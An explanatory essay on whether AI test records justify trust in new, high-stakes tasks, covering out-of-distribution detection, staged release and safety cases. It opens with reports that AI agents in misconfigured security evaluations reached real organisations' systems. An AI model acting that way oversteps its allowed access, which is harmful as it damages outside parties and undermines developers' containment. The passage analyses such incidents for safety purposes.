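In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their models had reached the systems of real organisations during security evaluations the developers had misconfigured. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents that year, and mentions that METR investigated them separately from its work on Anthropic's research.

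An evaluation of this kind relies on claims about its surroundings, for example that the targets are imitations and that the agent cannot reach anything outside the test. These are factual claims that can be false, although developers tend to treat them as part of the test's definition, and a high score is no evidence for them. These incidents are good evidence that developers can be wrong about the environment they sampled from, even when they built it themselves. Such errors also make a guarantee about the tested environment hard to use, because nobody can say exactly which environment was tested.

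The disclosures are much weaker evidence about how models handle tasks without precedent, because the evaluations set tasks like breaking into computer systems, and the models succeeded. The disclosures also don't include a rate, since nobody has published how many similar evaluations ran without an incident. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is superintelligence approaching?"), argue that the hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures, and that talk of models going rogue shifts the blame from companies to their products. That is a reasonable account of how a model got out of a misconfigured evaluation. It doesn't settle whether a model that has signs of being on a real system ought to stop, or whether it would, which a developer would have to test separately.

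### Bounds and evidence

Suppose a reservoir operator is considering using a model to control the spillway gates. The model has managed 500 ordinary floods in simulation and in practice without a mistake. A forecast now predicts a flood larger than any on record, and the operator will have only one chance to manage it.

On one view, a model's record justifies trust only in the environment where it was tested. The 500 floods limit the failure rate to 0.6% in ordinary floods, but not in this one. A use that is both unprecedented and dangerous therefore needs some justification other than the record. People can hold this view without expecting the model to fail.

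On the other view, a long record across varied tasks is evidence about a new one, though it isn't a bound. Imagine that the same model has turned out to be reliable at all 50 kinds of task that people have given it, from scheduling pumps to diagnosing faulty sensors. If every share of reliable kinds was equally plausible beforehand, and if the new flood is exchangeable with the 50 kinds, the probability that the model is reliable in it is 51/52, or 98%. Few operators would accept that last condition for a record flood. One who gives it an 80% chance of holding, and puts the model's reliability at even odds otherwise, gets

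0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50% = 88%.

It would be strange to ignore the record, since someone without one might have said 50%. But the 80% is the operator's judgement of how much the new flood has in common with past tasks, and none of the 50 kinds of past task tests that judgement.

Extrapolating from a record can go wrong in either direction. In January 2026 Cotra used the trend in METR's measurements to forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Naam, looking at real work instead of benchmarks, thinks that extrapolations from the same chart are far too optimistic. Both can be right, since the trend is a better guide to further tasks of METR's kind than to work in general. The best case for the trend comes from a reader in the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, who argues that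 it doesn't depend on a few tasks from one year, because it has continued for six years and other data sets show a similar trend. That supports extrapolation along the dimension the data sets share. Similarly, Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 should raise expectations for other unfamiliar games much more than for floods.

The two views give different advice only when failure would be very harmful. If success brings benefit B and failure does harm C, using the model is better than leaving it off when its probability of success exceeds C/(B + C). If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%, and the operator's 88% is a good reason to go ahead. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the threshold is 99.9%. A record of 50 kinds of task can't justify that much confidence, because it supports at most 98% even if the operator is certain that the new flood is exchangeable with them. So the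 second view is right about what the operator should believe, but for the most dangerous tasks the first is right that the model should stay off unless there are separate grounds for trusting it.

### Detecting novelty and abstaining

A system could detect that a task is unlike its training and hand it to a person. The detector has to learn from familiar examples alone, because nobody has examples of what is still to come. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper from 2022 on when this is possible. In their model, a share α of the inputs in use is novel. A detector's error is

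(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs it flags) + α × (share of novel inputs it accepts).

Detection is learnable for a class of situations if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the class.

With no restriction on the situations, detecting novel inputs isn't learnable, because they can look exactly like familiar ones. Suppose every input, familiar or novel, is the message "please revert", and a fraction α of inputs are novel. Accepting the message gives an error of α, and flagging it gives 1 − α. The better choice depends on whether α is above a half, but the training data are the same for every α, so no amount of data will help.

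Fang and colleagues prove that detection can fail even when familiar and novel inputs never coincide, in particular for any set of detectors that has a finite VC dimension, includes a way to flag each possible input, and can accept infinitely many inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove the restriction on detectors and get a similar result. For every learning rule, there are situations without overlap in which its expected error is at least about α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are novel. If a tenth are novel, that is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%. Detection is hard because novel inputs may lie in the gaps between familiar examples, however many examples there are, and a detector that flags all the gaps will also flag most familiar inputs.

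Novelty detection is learnable if every novel input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any given accuracy.

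The number of examples needed can be enormous. If familiar inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides 10τ long, covering it takes nearly four billion examples. With only a million, the detector would still be safe, but it would flag almost every familiar input, and people would probably switch it off. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data have convenient properties. Fang and colleagues expect detectors to work when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but advise against relying on one detector everywhere.

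These theorems are also about new inputs, but a task can be new even when its inputs are familiar. In world B only the correct answers change, so a detector that uses only the strings can't identify the first-bit question as new, although one that also uses the instructions might.

Abstaining requires no examples of the new task, so it can work on the first attempt if the task is far from the familiar ones by a measure chosen in advance. It also requires a safe alternative. The reservoir operator can take over the gates if a skilled crew is on duty. But a correct warning won't protect the dam if the crew has never managed such a flood either, or if the model took over because people had no time to act.

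### Releasing in stages and running trials

Developers can also limit how much depends on a system until they have seen it at work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which companies evaluate models during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if safeguards are insufficient. In a staged release, developers start with a small group of users and expand if nothing goes wrong.

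Suppose the first stage covers 1,000 tasks without a failure, and the second covers 10,000. If the tasks in both come from the same environment, the failure rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, so up to 30 failures in the second stage would be unsurprising. Staging limits the damage done before someone notices a problem, which is useful as long as failures are visible, quick to appear and reversible.

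The premise is that later users resemble earlier ones, but they may not. Volunteers in a first stage are often more skilled and more forgiving than the public, and a small first stage, like a small training sample, will miss rare kinds of task. The flood has no first stage. The operator could try the model on smaller floods and work upwards, but relying on the results means assuming that a larger flood is the same problem on a larger scale. That assumption fails if, say, water above a certain level starts to carry trees into the gates.

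With trial data from the new task itself, the operator could use the bounds that hold for any task, as long as later cases come from the same distribution as the trials. An event that happens only once provides no such data. A simulator can produce thousands of record floods, but the results then apply to simulated floods, and the operator has to justify assuming that real floods behave the same way. Simulation is still useful because failure in the simulator is a strong reason not to use a model.

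### Making the argument in advance

Engineers who must succeed on the first attempt usually write down why they expect to. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

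A safety case starts with a claim about the system in a stated setting and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For the flood, the top claim might be that the dam will survive whatever the model does with the gates. One supporting claim could be that if the gates stay shut, an ungated overflow channel will carry the water. Another could be that if all the gates open at once, the river below will stay within its banks. Hydraulic calculations and measurements of the channel can support both, and neither claim depends on how the model behaves.

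An argument like this can work on a first and only attempt, which the record of 500 floods cannot do alone. It still relies on a premise about the future, that the flood won't exceed the capacity of the overflow channel. But that premise concerns rainfall and the size of the valley, and there is evidence for it independent of the model's training tasks, as there is for the laws of mechanics in the robot arm example.

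A safety case may not rest on evidence of this kind. If one of its supporting claims is that the model passed 1,000 tests, that claim needs the task-IID assumption as much as the bare test score did. Doubts about separate claims also add up. A case that needs ten claims to be true, each with a 1% chance of error, can have up to a 10% chance of containing an error, not counting the chance that something was overlooked. To justify 99.9% confidence, each of the ten claims would need a chance of error of about one in ten thousand.

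The argument is harder to make for general-purpose agents because it is difficult to list what they could do. A spillway has a few gates with known positions, whereas an agent with a computer account can run programs, send messages and use any service it can reach. A developer can still argue from limits on access, for example that the agent's machine has no connection to outside systems. If this is true, the agent's record matters much less, but somebody has to check the machine's connections directly, because the misconfigured evaluations also relied on claims about what the models could reach.
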